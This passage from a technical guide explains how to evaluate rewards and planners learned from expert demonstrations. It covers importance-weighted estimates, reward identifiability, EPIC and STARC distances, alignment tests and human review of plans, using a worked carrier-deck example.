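Here Gᵢ is the result for patient i, such as 1 for survival and 0 for death. The symbol Π means we multiply the ratios for all of that patient's decisions.

Suppose a log contains records of 100 similar patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Clinicians give such patients a drug 10% of the time, and the new policy would always give it. The ten patients who received the drug each get a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and the other 90 get a weight of zero. If eight of the ten survived, the estimated survival rate is 10 × 8/100 = 80%. But this estimate uses the outcomes of only ten patients, and eight survivors out of ten is compatible with a true rate from 49% to 94%.

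The estimate can also exceed 100%. If 12 patients happened to receive the drug and 11 survived, it would be 110%. A common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of n, which gives 11/12, or 92%. Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026) write in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data* that this introduces a small bias but makes the estimates more stable.

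The problem is much worse for long sequences of decisions. If a policy always picks a single action in a given situation, a patient counts towards the estimate only if the clinicians chose the policy's action at every step. The 1,684 admissions in Benac and colleagues' hospital data average about 59 decisions each. Ordinary IRL matched 63.2% of the clinicians' actions there. If matches were independent, a policy with that rate would have about a two in a trillion chance of matching all 59, so the log would almost certainly contain no usable admission. Under the same assumption, even a policy that matched 95% of actions would fully match only about 82 admissions. Short admissions would match most often, so the estimate would also overrepresent patients who recovered or died quickly.

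The method therefore works less well the more a policy would change current practice. If clinicians never gave the drug, the log contains no evidence of its effect. Gaps in the log cause problems here too. If clinicians reserved the drug for the patients who looked worst, and nobody recorded this, the drug will seem less effective than it is.

A doubly robust estimate reduces some of these problems. It starts with a model's prediction of the results under the new policy, then adds a correction based on the model's weighted errors on the log. With enough data, it gives the right answer if either the outcome model or the estimated probabilities b are right. Girard and colleagues, who study software that sets exercises for students, check whether several such estimates agree. But if the policy departs far from the log, the correction depends on very few cases and the model has to extrapolate,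 so agreement between the estimates is only weak evidence that they are right.

### Deciding what counts as success in advance

With seven measures and many possible test situations, almost any planner will look good on something. The engineer should therefore settle the test with the operators before seeing any results. For the carrier deck, the procedure could look like this:

1. Choose the measures and keep them separate. *NuPlan* (2021), for example, lists similarity to human driving separately from rule violations and reaching the goal. For the deck, the list might be agreement with handlers, mission time, lowest fuel in the air and crashes.
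2. Give several handlers the same cases and measure how often they agree with each other.
3. Set a margin for each measure. The planner might have to come within five percentage points of the handlers' own agreement, add no more than two minutes to a mission, and have a crash rate below one in 1,000.
4. Choose the test situations, including ordinary days, frequent strip failures, fuel leaks and awkward decks that a good handler would have avoided. Hold back whole missions and, if possible, some conditions that the training records don't contain.
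5. Calculate the number of cases. The crash limit alone requires about 3,000 simulated missions without a crash, and more if the planner is allowed one or two.
6. Run a cloned policy and a carefully tuned hand-written reward through the same missions, with the same random breakdowns.
7. Report every measure for every type of situation, with its interval. If the engineer changes the planner after seeing the results, test the new version on fresh situations, because it may now fit the old ones too well.

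## When matching behaviour hides a different goal

A planner can agree with the experts on every record and still have learned the wrong reward. Suppose a handler refuels aircraft when this takes 5 extra minutes and skips refuelling when it takes 20. Let w be the number of minutes that count as equal to one crash. As before, refuelling lowers the crash risk by 0.9 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 0.009w extra minutes. The handler's choices therefore show that w lies between about 556 and 2,222.

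One planner has w = 600 and another has w = 2,000. The table gives the score for refuelling minus the score for skipping.

| Extra minutes to refuel | w = 600 | w = 2,000 | Handler's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.4, refuel | +13, refuel | Refuel |
| 10 | −4.6, skip | +8, refuel | No cases |
| 20 | −14.6, skip | −2, skip | Skip |

Both planners match every recorded decision, so they score perfectly on agreement, whole plans and feature expectations. But if the handler's true weight is 2,000, the first planner loses the equivalent of eight minutes every time refuelling takes ten minutes. A thousand more records of 5-minute and 20-minute days would not reveal this if the handler always makes the same choices on them.

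### Why so many rewards fit

Researchers call this the identifiability problem, and it can involve much more than one uncertain weight. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration because every policy is optimal under it, so a planner that optimised it could do anything. The same is true of any reward that is constant across states and actions, and Kim and colleagues note that their method cannot rule out such a reward however many demonstrators it combines.

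Other changes to a reward are less dangerous. Multiplying it by a positive number leaves the ranking of plans unchanged, which is why we had to fix the value of a minute before estimating w. Another such change is potential shaping:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state, and Φ, the potential, can be any function that gives each state a number. In the discounted sum of rewards along a plan, the γΦ(s′) from each step cancels the −Φ(s) from the next. The only Φ term left is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every plan that starts in s₀.

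For example, let Φ be 10 when an aircraft's tanks are full and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.98. Refuelling earns an extra 9.8 points. Each later step with full tanks subtracts 0.2 points, and the step on which the fuel drops subtracts 10. Discounted back to the moment of refuelling, these penalties total 9.8 points and cancel the bonus, so the best plan stays the same. An engineer who noticed only the bonus might wrongly conclude that handlers value full tanks.

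A third change is possible when outcomes are random. Suppose an aircraft on approach catches a wire 90% of the time. We could add 1 point for each catch and subtract 9 for each miss, and the average reward would stay the same (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0).

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of these three changes turns one into the other. Such differences are harmless while conditions stay the same. But if bad weather raises the chance of a miss to 20%, the adjustment in the last example averages −1 point per approach, and the planner may start to avoid landings. Skalse and Abate also show that no standard IRL model can guarantee a reward that still works after arbitrary changes in the transition probabilities or discount factor.

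Finally, records contain no information about the reward in situations that could not arise. If the handler could have entered a situation but avoided it, the records show only that it wasn't worth entering.

Restricting the form of the reward removes some of these possibilities. Michini and How's reward depends only on the current state, which rules out most potential shaping because the shaping term usually depends on the next state. This restriction does not determine the size of w.

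### Choosing what to record next

We could learn whether w is above or below 1,111 from one decision on a day when refuelling takes ten minutes. But when the landing strip keeps failing, refuelling lowers the crash risk by 3.7 percentage points, so a ten-minute delay is worthwhile for any w above 270. Every weight still in the range is above 270, so the decision would not narrow the range.

An engineer can also ask questions, and the most useful first one is whether the handler would refuel if it took 12.5 minutes, because the answer halves the 15-minute range. Four such questions narrow the range to less than one minute, which fixes w to within about 104.

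Another option is to ask the handler to compare plans they would never choose. For example, given one 5-minute day and one 20-minute day, is it better to refuel on both or skip on both? Refuelling on both is better if 0.018w > 25, or w > 1,389. This is the same threshold as in the 12.5-minute question, but the handler doesn't have to imagine an unfamiliar day.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, automate the choice of conditions. Their software has a fixed list of environments that share a reward but respond differently to actions. It works in two phases:

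1. Ask the expert for demonstrations in each environment in turn, until there is a rough estimate of the reward.
2. For each environment, calculate how strongly the best policy there would respond to small changes in the reward weights.
3. Compare this with the information already collected, ask for a demonstration where the gain is largest, update the estimate, and repeat from step 2.

In the refuelling example, suppose the current estimate is w = 1,111 and the noise parameter α is 1. The model predicts that the handler will refuel half the time on 10-minute days and 99.3% of the time on 5-minute days. The information in one decision is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of refuelling, so a decision on a 10-minute day gives about 38 times as much information as one on a 5-minute day.

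Villin and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated problems with 20 states and five actions. After 100 demonstrations, they measured each method's worst loss over 1,000 new environments, where lower is better. The ten training environments were about equally different from one another in one test, while in the other some were nearly alike and others were unusual.

| Method | Equally different | Unequally different |
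|---|---|---|
| Active choice, without the first phase | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

In the first column, nearly all the improvement came from having several environments, and choosing them carefully added little. Choosing carefully mattered much more in the second column. Cloning also beat IRL when both learned from a single environment, so a reward learned under one set of conditions may transfer no better than copied actions.

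In a second experiment with 100 mazes, active choice did as well with about 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked unsolvable mazes, where the expert could not reach any goal and wandered at random. This revealed that all the other squares were equally good. Similarly, a carrier scenario in which the landing strip never reopens might be worth recording even though no plan can succeed.

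These results come from small problems, and the experts were programs whose choices followed the noise model that the software assumed. The theory also shows that if a new environment depends on a part of the reward that none of the training environments reveals, some error will remain however many demonstrations are collected. An engineer with a deck simulator could easily vary pump speeds and failure rates, but would have to think of doing so.

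### A short test for a new planner

Sometimes the engineer already has a planner and only needs to know whether its reward is acceptable. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) compare this to a driving test, which uses a few well-chosen questions instead of years on the road. They count a planner as aligned if its regret under the tester's reward is at most ε from every starting state.

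To build an exact test (with ε = 0), the software first finds the best action a in each state s under the tester's reward. For every worse action b, it then writes down the condition

w′·(µ(s, a) − µ(s, b)) > 0

where w′ is the planner's list of weights and µ(s, a) is the feature expectations from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. Finally, it drops every condition that the others already imply. The strict inequality matters because the all-zero reward would pass a test that allowed ties.

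Suppose officers have settled on w = 1,000, and refuelling can take 2, 5, 8, 10, 15 or 20 extra minutes. The planner should refuel in the first three cases and skip refuelling in the others. A planner that refuels at 8 minutes has a weight above 889, so it would also refuel at 2 and 5. One that skips at 10 has a weight below 1,111, so it would also skip at 15 and 20. The officers can therefore check each new version of the planner on all six cases by testing only the 8- and 10-minute ones.

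The shortcut works only if the planner maximises a reward built from these features. If the engineer can see only the planner's actions, no exact test exists, because a policy that acts correctly in a state today might act differently there tomorrow. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of picking states for an approximate test. The most accurate was to pick the states from which a learner could best infer the tester's reward. Picking states where the best action was far better than the average one produced many redundant tests.

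People who can't write down their reward can still say which of two plans they prefer, and software can turn their answers into a test. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, the best tests classified every reward correctly, and one needed only six of the 100 questions the person had answered. In a pilot study with real people's answers, accuracy was 72%. That is too low to approve a planner for a carrier deck, though the study was a small first attempt.

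Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially constructed environments are enough to check a planner for every environment with the same states and reward. But the tester must be free to build any environment, however unrealistic, and must see the planner's entire policy in each one.

### When the model of the expert is wrong

Skalse and Abate (2022) study what happens when someone's behaviour doesn't fit the model of choice that an IRL method assumes, even with unlimited records of that behaviour. They examine three common models. The first assumes that people always choose optimally. The second is the Boltzmann model, which Ramachandran and Amir use, and it assumes that better actions are exponentially more likely. The third is maximum causal entropy, a version of maximum entropy IRL for problems with random outcomes.

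| Model | When the inferred reward has the right best policies | When it ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | Only if the model is exactly right | Not guaranteed even then |
| Boltzmann | If the person chooses the best action most often and every other action sometimes | If only the noise level is wrong |
| Causal entropy | For some departures that are hard to describe simply | If only the weight on entropy is wrong |

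The Boltzmann model therefore works for a careless handler whose most frequent choice is still the best one, but not for a handler who usually makes the wrong choice, for example because of a mistaken belief about crash risk.

In the earlier example, the assumed noise level changed w from 800 to 1,044, but we had records from ordinary days only and had fixed the value of a minute. The last column rests on Skalse and Abate's assumption that the software has the person's choice probabilities for every situation. If the software also had data on how often the handler refuelled on slow days, and could adjust the value of a minute, a wrong noise level would only rescale the reward.

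A wrong discount factor is more serious. Suppose a crash would happen 100 steps after the decision to skip refuelling, and a handler with a discount factor of 0.99 is just willing to spend five minutes to reduce its probability by 0.009. The handler's weight on a crash is then 5/(0.009 × 0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 1,518. Software that assumes a discount factor of 0.98 will infer a weight of 4,189. When the same danger is only ten steps away, the handler would spend at most 12 minutes to reduce it, but a planner using the software's values would spend up to 31. Engineers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and it is hard to work out afterwards which one a person was using, if any.

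*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calculates how large the errors can get, on a scale from 0 (the two rewards rank all policies identically) to 1 (they are opposites). For all three models, even a tiny mistake in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to an error of 0.5, which Skalse and Abate consider very large.

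Tiny errors in the observed behaviour can be just as harmful for the Boltzmann and causal entropy models. Suppose one handler values refuelling at 0.001 points more than skipping, and another at 0.001 points less. With α = 1, the first refuels 50.025% of the time and the second 49.975%. No realistic log would be enough to distinguish them, but a planner maximising the first handler's reward would always refuel, while one maximising the second's would always skip.

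These are worst cases. In the last example, either handler loses only a thousandth of a point under the wrong plan. The scale doesn't reflect this because it measures the direction of a reward and not its size. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards, for instance by using prior knowledge about them, might remove some of the bad cases. Their results are mathematical, so they don't show how often such errors occur in real records. But they do show that it is risky to treat an inferred weight as a measurement of what operators want, especially when nobody has tested whether the weight changes with other discount factors and transition probabilities.

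### Measuring the distance between two rewards

An engineer can't tell whether two rewards rank plans the same way by subtracting one set of numbers from the other. A reward and its double rank every plan identically, but the difference between them can be large. The difference can also be small between two rewards that rank every plan in opposite order, if both rewards are very small. A useful distance has to ignore differences that don't affect the ranking.

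Gleave and colleagues proposed one in 2020 called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. As Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, describe it, the calculation has three steps:

1. Replace each reward R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)], where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random. This cancels any potential shaping.
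2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over random transitions.
3. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

EPIC doesn't require a model of the environment, which is convenient when the transition probabilities are uncertain. But because it draws the states before and after an action independently, it compares rewards for impossible events, such as an aircraft jumping from the refuelling station to the landing queue. It also counts the harmless adjustment for caught and missed wires as a real difference.

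STARC, which stands for Standardised Reward Comparison, uses the transition probabilities to avoid both problems:

1. Pick any fixed policy π, and replace R(s, a, s′) with the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′), where S′ is the random next state and V is the expected return from following π. The result is how much better or worse action a is than following π.
2. Divide each adjusted reward by its overall size, unless it is zero.
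3. Measure the distance between the results, for example as half the straight-line distance.

We can try this on the planners with w = 600 and w = 2,000, letting π be the policy that always skips refuelling. For days with 5, 10 and 20 extra minutes, the advantage of refuelling is (0.4, −4.6, −14.6) for the first planner and (13, 8, −2) for the second. Scaled to length 1, these lists are almost at right angles, and the distance is 0.71. Rewards that fit the same records perfectly can therefore be nearly unrelated.

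Without the 10-minute days, the planners make identical choices, but the distance falls only to 0.64 because they still rank second-best plans differently. If the only options are to refuel on both remaining days or skip both, the planner with w = 600 chooses to skip and the other chooses to refuel. This difference matters when a solver can't find the best plan and returns another, as may have happened with eight aircraft on the carrier deck.

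According to Skalse and colleagues, a small EPIC distance limits the regret between policies that are optimal for each reward, while a small STARC distance limits the worst-case regret for any pair of policies, including those from an imperfect solver. STARC also gives a lower bound on worst-case regret, so a large distance means that optimising one reward can produce poor results under the other. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC provides neither bound on regret as they define it, and report that STARC tracked worst-case regret much more closely in their experiments. STARC is their own measure, however, and their definition of regret is part of the disagreement.

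### Accurate on the records, wrong when optimised

A learned reward can score the recorded situations in held-out data correctly and still be wrong in situations the planner reaches. The planner searches for high scores, and that search can take it away from the situations in the data.

Suppose a learned reward is exactly right on all but one of the 10,000 steps in a log. On that step, an aircraft was blocking a catapult, and the reward was 50 points too high. The average error is only 0.005 points because handlers always move such an aircraft at once and the situation hardly appears in the log. But a planner can leave the aircraft there and collect the extra 50 points at every step.

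Fluri and colleagues prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that a learned reward can be accurate on its training data and still lead to high regret when a planner optimises it. An engineer should therefore also check the reward on the planner's own plans. If the reward overrates any of them, the engineer can add those plans to the training data, relearn the reward and check again.

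One can also optimise a policy for the learned reward and score it by the true reward. Skalse and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation and makes it hard to tell whether a poor result comes from the learned reward or the solver.

### Asking people to rank plans

Computing regret requires a reference reward that people trust, and so does using EPIC or STARC to measure how far a learned reward is from the right one. Operators rarely have such a reward. If they did, the planner could use it instead of a learned one. EPIC and STARC are still useful for comparing learned rewards with each other. If rewards fitted to the same records with different noise levels are far apart, the records don't determine what the operators want. Agreement between the rewards doesn't show that they are right, because they could all be wrong in the same way.

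The trajectory alignment coefficient, the metric from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that compares a reward's ranking of plans with a person's, needs no reference reward. A standard measure of agreement between two rankings without ties is Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose a handler ranks four ways of dealing with three days on which refuelling takes 5, 10 and 20 extra minutes. The scores below are relative to always skipping.

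| Plan | Handler's rank | Score if w = 600 | Score if w = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel on the 5- and 10-minute days | 1 | −4.2 | 21 |
| Refuel on the 5-minute day only | 2 | 0.4 | 13 |
| Always refuel | 3 | −18.8 | 19 |
| Always skip | 4 | 0 | 0 |

With w = 2,000, five of the six pairs are in the handler's order, so τ = 0.67. With w = 600, only three are, so τ = 0. The ranking clearly separates two rewards that the handler's recorded decisions could not separate, and the handler never had to say how many minutes a crash is worth.

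The result depends on which plans the handler sees. If those plans all handle emergencies the same way, even a perfect score doesn't show whether the planner and the handler agree about emergencies. Like the pairwise comparison of landing orders, tau gives every pair equal weight. An engineer should include some plans that the planner rates highly and some that differ only in a dangerous detail, and should examine each disagreement as well as the overall score.

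## Examining behaviour and rewards case by case

Even if a planner agrees with handlers on 98% of decisions, people have to look at individual cases to learn which decisions differ and whether the differences matter. They can also read the learned reward itself, which sometimes reveals a mistake before it leads to a bad plan.

### Two plans side by side

In a replay review, experienced operators compare what an expert did in a recorded situation with what the planner would have done. On the carrier deck it could work like this:

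1. Load the recorded situation into the simulator and run the planner from there, with the same breakdowns as in the record.
2. Show the two plans next to each other without revealing which is the planner's.
3. Mark the first decision on which they differ, since many later differences follow from it.
4. Ask the reviewers to put the difference into one of four classes and write down why.

| Class | Example | What the engineer does next |
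|---|---|---|
| Harmless | An aircraft parks in a different but equally convenient spot | Stops counting such differences as errors |
| Better | A leaking aircraft moves up one place instead of 11, and the mission ends sooner | Asks what the expert's extra caution was for |
| Worse | An aircraft launches on half a tank while the landing strip keeps failing | Looks for the cause |
| Unexplained | A working catapult stands idle for ten minutes | Changes one input at a time until the delay disappears |

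When the planner's plan is worse than the expert's, the engineer can score both with the planner's own reward, averaged over many simulated missions. If the expert's plan scores higher, the solver failed to find a higher-scoring plan. If it scores lower, the reward or the model of the deck is at fault.

The procedure resembles the after-action review, which the U.S. Army devised in the 1970s to go over what happened, why, and what should change. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues tested a version for AI systems in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022) and found that it made people who knew the subject more effective at finding an AI's faults. The researchers suspect that having participants label what they saw also helped, by encouraging them to look beyond individual mistakes. In earlier work, reviewers chose their own approach, and Oregon State University reports that their success varied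 widely.

*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes software for after-action reviews. The software plays the human's and the AI's views of a mission in sync beside a timeline, and reviewers can ask a language model what the AI was doing. Reviewers should check its answers against the timeline, because a fluent explanation can be wrong.

### Choosing the decisions that matter most

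Even a four-aircraft mission in Michini and How's simulator lasts more than 2,000 steps, and on most of them the choice of action hardly matters. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, suggest showing people only the critical states, where acting at random would be much worse than acting well. A state s is critical if

maxₐ Q(s, a) − (average of Q(s, a) over all actions) > t

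Here Q(s, a) is the planner's estimate of the return from taking action a, and t is a threshold the engineer chooses. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) subtracts the value of the worst action instead of the average, and shows a short clip around each important state.

Both measures rely on the planner's own estimates, which is a problem if its reward is wrong. For example, the planner from the previous section uses w = 600, but the handler's true weight might be 2,000. The table shows the gap between the better and the worse choice on each kind of day.

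| Extra minutes to refuel | Gap if w = 600 (planner) | Gap if w = 2,000 (handler) | Same choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 13 | Yes |
| 10 | 4.6 | 8 | No |
| 20 | 14.6 | 2 | Yes |

The planner's estimates rank the days in the opposite order to the handler's. If reviewers had time for only one case, the software would pick the 20-minute day, when the planner does what the handler would do. Amir and Amir warn that a poor policy's estimates may not identify the situations people consider important, and suggest combining several policies' estimates.

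Still, choosing cases this way can help. Amir and Amir asked 40 people to choose between three Pac-Man programs with average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Participants saw five clips of each program. The odds of choosing the better one were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips were misleading, apparently because the best program took more risks early on.

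In a second experiment, with 48 people, a version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids showing similar clips raised the odds of a correct choice between the two most evenly matched programs by another factor of 4.2. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In one comparison, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident.

Huang and colleagues tested two policies for driving on a simulated motorway. One crashed every 700 steps on average, the other every 640. Sixty people saw ten critical states for each policy, ten random states, or a one-minute drive, and then said in which situations they would take over the steering. Only those who had seen critical states took over significantly more often from the worse policy. But seeing critical states also made people trust both policies more, so they were less inclined than the other groups to take over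 from either.

### Where two policies part

Showing each policy's most important moments can hide the differences between them. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, point out that two good policies may face the same critical moments and handle them identically. Their algorithm looks for disagreements instead:

1. Run policy A in the simulator and check at every step what policy B would do.
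2. When the two differ, let each continue separately for a few steps.
3. Score the disagreement by |V(s_A) − V(s_B)|, where s_A and s_B are the states they reach and V adds up both policies' estimates of a state's value, after putting them on a common scale.
4. Go back to the point of disagreement and continue with policy A.
5. Repeat the whole process with the roles reversed, and show the highest-scoring disagreements as paired clips.

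The score depends on where the policies end up because some differences in their actions have no lasting effect. Two cars that overtake on different sides may be in the same place a few seconds later. In the refuelling example, comparing the planners with w = 600 and w = 2,000 would identify the 10-minute day, the only one on which they differ.

Amitai and Amir asked 74 people which of two programs was better at Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. For all three pairs of programs, people who saw where the two programs disagreed chose correctly significantly more often than people who saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each program. Some people who saw the separate summaries seem to have rejected the best program because one clip showed its frog hopping between logs, which looked indecisive.

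In a second study, 45 people tried to identify differences in driving style, and the advantage of disagreement clips was less clear. The clips did significantly better in one comparison, mostly because the separate summary of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane.

On the carrier deck, an engineer could compare the learned planner with a hand-tuned one, or with a policy cloned from the handler's records. The clone may be wrong in situations the handler never faced, so a real handler should judge the cases where the two policies disagree. Looking for patterns in these cases also helps. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) collects the states that two policies reach after they disagree, to compare what they prefer. On the deck, this might show that one planner regularly ends up with a shorter landing queue but less fuel in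 the air.

### Failures that reviewers don't see

A review of 20 random missions will probably miss a mistake that the planner makes in one mission in 100. Selecting cases by importance makes the review more likely to catch the mistake if the planner's estimates reflect the danger, and less likely if they don't.

People also notice a wrong action more readily than a missing case. In another study by Huang and colleagues, 72 people viewed cases that a program for the table-tennis game Pong treated as critical. Trust fell sharply when one of the cases showed a wrong move. It did not fall significantly when the display left out an important kind of shot, even though the omission suggested that the program did not treat that kind of shot as critical. The study had only about 12 people for each version of the display, so it could easily have missed a small effect. But a reviewer on a carrier would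 have far more possible omissions to think of.

Reviewers then have to guess what the planner would do in cases they haven't seen. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) compares two simulated readers, one that expects similar actions in similar situations and one that infers the policy's goals. In a grid world, they predicted 63% and 91% of unseen actions, respectively, from summaries designed for their own way of reasoning, but 20–24% from summaries designed for the other reader's. Two handlers who watch the same clips might also form different expectations of the planner.

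Reviewers can also be persuaded by a plausible plan that they would never have thought of. One precaution is to ask them to write down their own plan before they see the planner's. Another is to combine randomly chosen cases with cases where policies choose different actions, cases the policy rarely encounters, and cases where its choice of action is uncertain. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes ways to find the last two kinds.

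Reviewers can also choose which cases to examine. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, which finds clips that match a user's description of a behaviour. A handler could ask for every case in which a leaking aircraft waits while another lands, but this method helps only with problems that somebody already suspects.

*From Actions to Words* (2025) replaces the clips with written summaries and tests whether readers can match each summary to the right agent, a check that would also suit a planner's documentation. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) summarises the behaviour of several agents working together, as aircraft do on a deck. In a study of 20 people, its summaries helped participants answer questions about how the agents coordinated. These studies mostly use games or small simulations and people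 without professional experience of the task, so their results may not apply to handlers reviewing a deck schedule.

### Bad days designed with operators

Experienced handlers are best placed to suggest emergencies to stage in the simulator, because they know which problems tend to occur together. For example, the arresting gear might jam while the lowest aircraft in the queue is leaking fuel, or a second catapult might fail just before a launch deadline. As with the numerical tests, the handlers should decide in advance what they would find unacceptable.

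The engineer can then vary one thing at a time and note where the plan changes. With w = 600, the planner refuels on an ordinary day if doing so adds less than 5.4 minutes (0.009 × 600). When the strip keeps failing, the limit rises to 22.2 minutes (0.037 × 600). A handler who has no opinion about w may still have a strong one about whether to hold up a launch for 20 minutes.

Conflicting orders need separate scenarios. For example, one officer may want the priority aircraft to land first, while another wants the one with the least fuel to do so. A planner with a single reward function will resolve the conflict according to its weights, and nobody may realise that the schedule goes against one officer's order. Reviewers should therefore check both which aircraft lands first and whether the display shows the conflict.

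Software can help to find revealing situations. *CRED* (2026) designs environments that bring out trade-offs, and people then choose which of two robot movements they prefer. In a study of 25 people at a university, participants rated the ease of choosing 6 out of 7 with CRED, compared with 4.5 for randomly varied environments and 5 for another method. The participants were not experts, and the robots did tabletop or navigation tasks, so the study supports designing the situations but is little evidence about emergencies. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions a method that shows the user a counterexample to a requirement for a network. On the deck, the requirement might be never to launch while someone is inside the warning line.

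### Reading the weights

A reward function is worth reading directly because it applies to every situation, including those no reviewer has seen. If it is a weighted sum, the signs and sizes of the weights can both be misleading, even though they are the obvious things to check.

The size of a weight depends on its units. If an engineer measures fuel in tonnes instead of kilograms, the weight on fuel becomes 1,000 times as large and the plans stay the same. It is better to multiply each weight by how much the feature usually differs between competing plans, as in this invented example:

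| Feature | Weight | Usual difference between plans | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| Aircraft moved on deck | −0.2 | 40 | 8 |
| Crashes | −800 | 0.001 | 0.8 |

The crash weight is by far the largest, but moving aircraft around usually has ten times as much effect on which plan scores highest, and a handler might well object to that.

The meaning of a weight's sign depends on how the engineer wrote the reward formula. Rosbach and colleagues put a minus sign in front of every weight, so a positive weight in their planner is a penalty. Signs can also mislead in Michini and How's nine location counts, because every aircraft is always at exactly one location. Adding 5 to all nine weights therefore raises the reward of every state by the same amount, which doesn't change the ranking of plans if the planner scores them all over the same period. Only the differences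 between the nine weights are meaningful. For example, if the landing queue had a weight of −2 and every other location −5, the reward would favour keeping aircraft in the queue despite the minus sign.

One feature can also stand in for another. Suppose that in the records the aircraft at the front of the landing queue is always the one with the least fuel. Weights of −4 on waiting at the front and 0 on low fuel then fit as well as 0 and −4, or −10 and +6. These weights lead to different plans once an aircraft with a fuel leak joins the back of the queue. An engineer can check for this problem by refitting the reward on different halves of the records. If two weights change a lot while their sum stays about the same, nobody should interpret either one alone.

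### The gate in Nottingham

In the Google Maps study, Barnes and colleagues learned a value for each link, which acted as a correction to the rest of the reward. These corrections started at zero, and training penalised their absolute size, so a large correction needed strong support from drivers' routes.

Google had wrongly marked the gated road in Nottingham as private, and the reward penalised it heavily. But the gate is never closed, so drivers went through it rather than take the long, narrow detour. The software learned a large positive correction to offset the penalty.

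Someone who mistook the correction for a preference would conclude that drivers especially like this road. The remedy is to fix the map and then relearn the correction. Without relearning, the bonus could remain after the penalty is gone and draw too much traffic to the road.

Barnes and colleagues found similar cases in two American cities by looking for the largest corrections. In Spokane, the map wrongly showed that a road with flexible posts on it was drivable, and the software learned a large negative correction. In Syracuse, the correction was positive, as in Nottingham, but the Syracuse road is occasionally closed. A permanent bonus would be wrong on those days, so the map needs to record the closures.

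The same method could work on the carrier deck, where there are only a few locations to correct. A large penalty on one catapult would be a reason to ask the crew about it. They might mention a fault, a blind spot or a habit, and each would need a different change to the planner.

### Looking inside a neural reward

No single weight in a neural network has an obvious meaning, but an engineer can still measure exchange rates by changing the inputs slightly. Suppose that, on an ordinary day, one extra minute lowers the network's reward by 0.02, and an extra 0.1 percentage points of crash risk lowers it by 0.016. A crash then counts for

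(0.016 / 0.001) / 0.02 = 800 minutes

With a weighted sum, this figure would be the same in every state, but with a network it can vary. If the same extra risk lowers the reward by only 0.004 when the strip keeps failing, a crash counts for just 200 minutes on the days when crashes are most likely. The engineer should therefore repeat the calculation in many realistic states and show the reviewers the states with the strangest results.

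Designers can also keep parts of the reward separate. Barnes and colleagues' best model added the link corrections to the output of a neural network, so people could read the corrections even though the network was opaque. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines clips of a Pac-Man program with a breakdown of its expected reward by source. A deck planner could show the expected minutes, fuel and crash risk under its own plan and the handler's, so a reviewer could see which of the three accounted for the planner's choice.

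## Asking operators to judge the plans

Reviewing cases helps an engineer find faults, but it doesn't show how often operators would follow the planner, or whether they should. Researchers have studied this by giving machine-made plans to air traffic controllers, doctors, nurses and military staff. The results depend heavily on the design of each trial, because people approve plans for reasons besides quality.

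### Advice copied from the person who receives it

Imagine a planner that suggests exactly what an operator once did in the same situation. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, found a way to test how people would respond to such a planner without building one. They use the term "strategic conformance" for the match between an aid's apparent way of solving problems and the operator's own. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland took part in the experiment, which Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, describes in full:

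1. The controllers handled short simulated traffic scenarios by hand. Each scenario contained one planned conflict between two aircraft that would come too close if nobody acted.
2. Over the next two weeks, the researchers turned the recorded solutions into "automated" advice.
3. The controllers returned and handled the same traffic. This time an aid suggested a solution to the planned conflict, and they had 15 seconds to accept or reject it.

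Half the advice followed the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half followed a colleague's different solution to the same conflict. The researchers had rotated the scenarios and renamed the exit points, and the controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

| Source of the advice | Accepted | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
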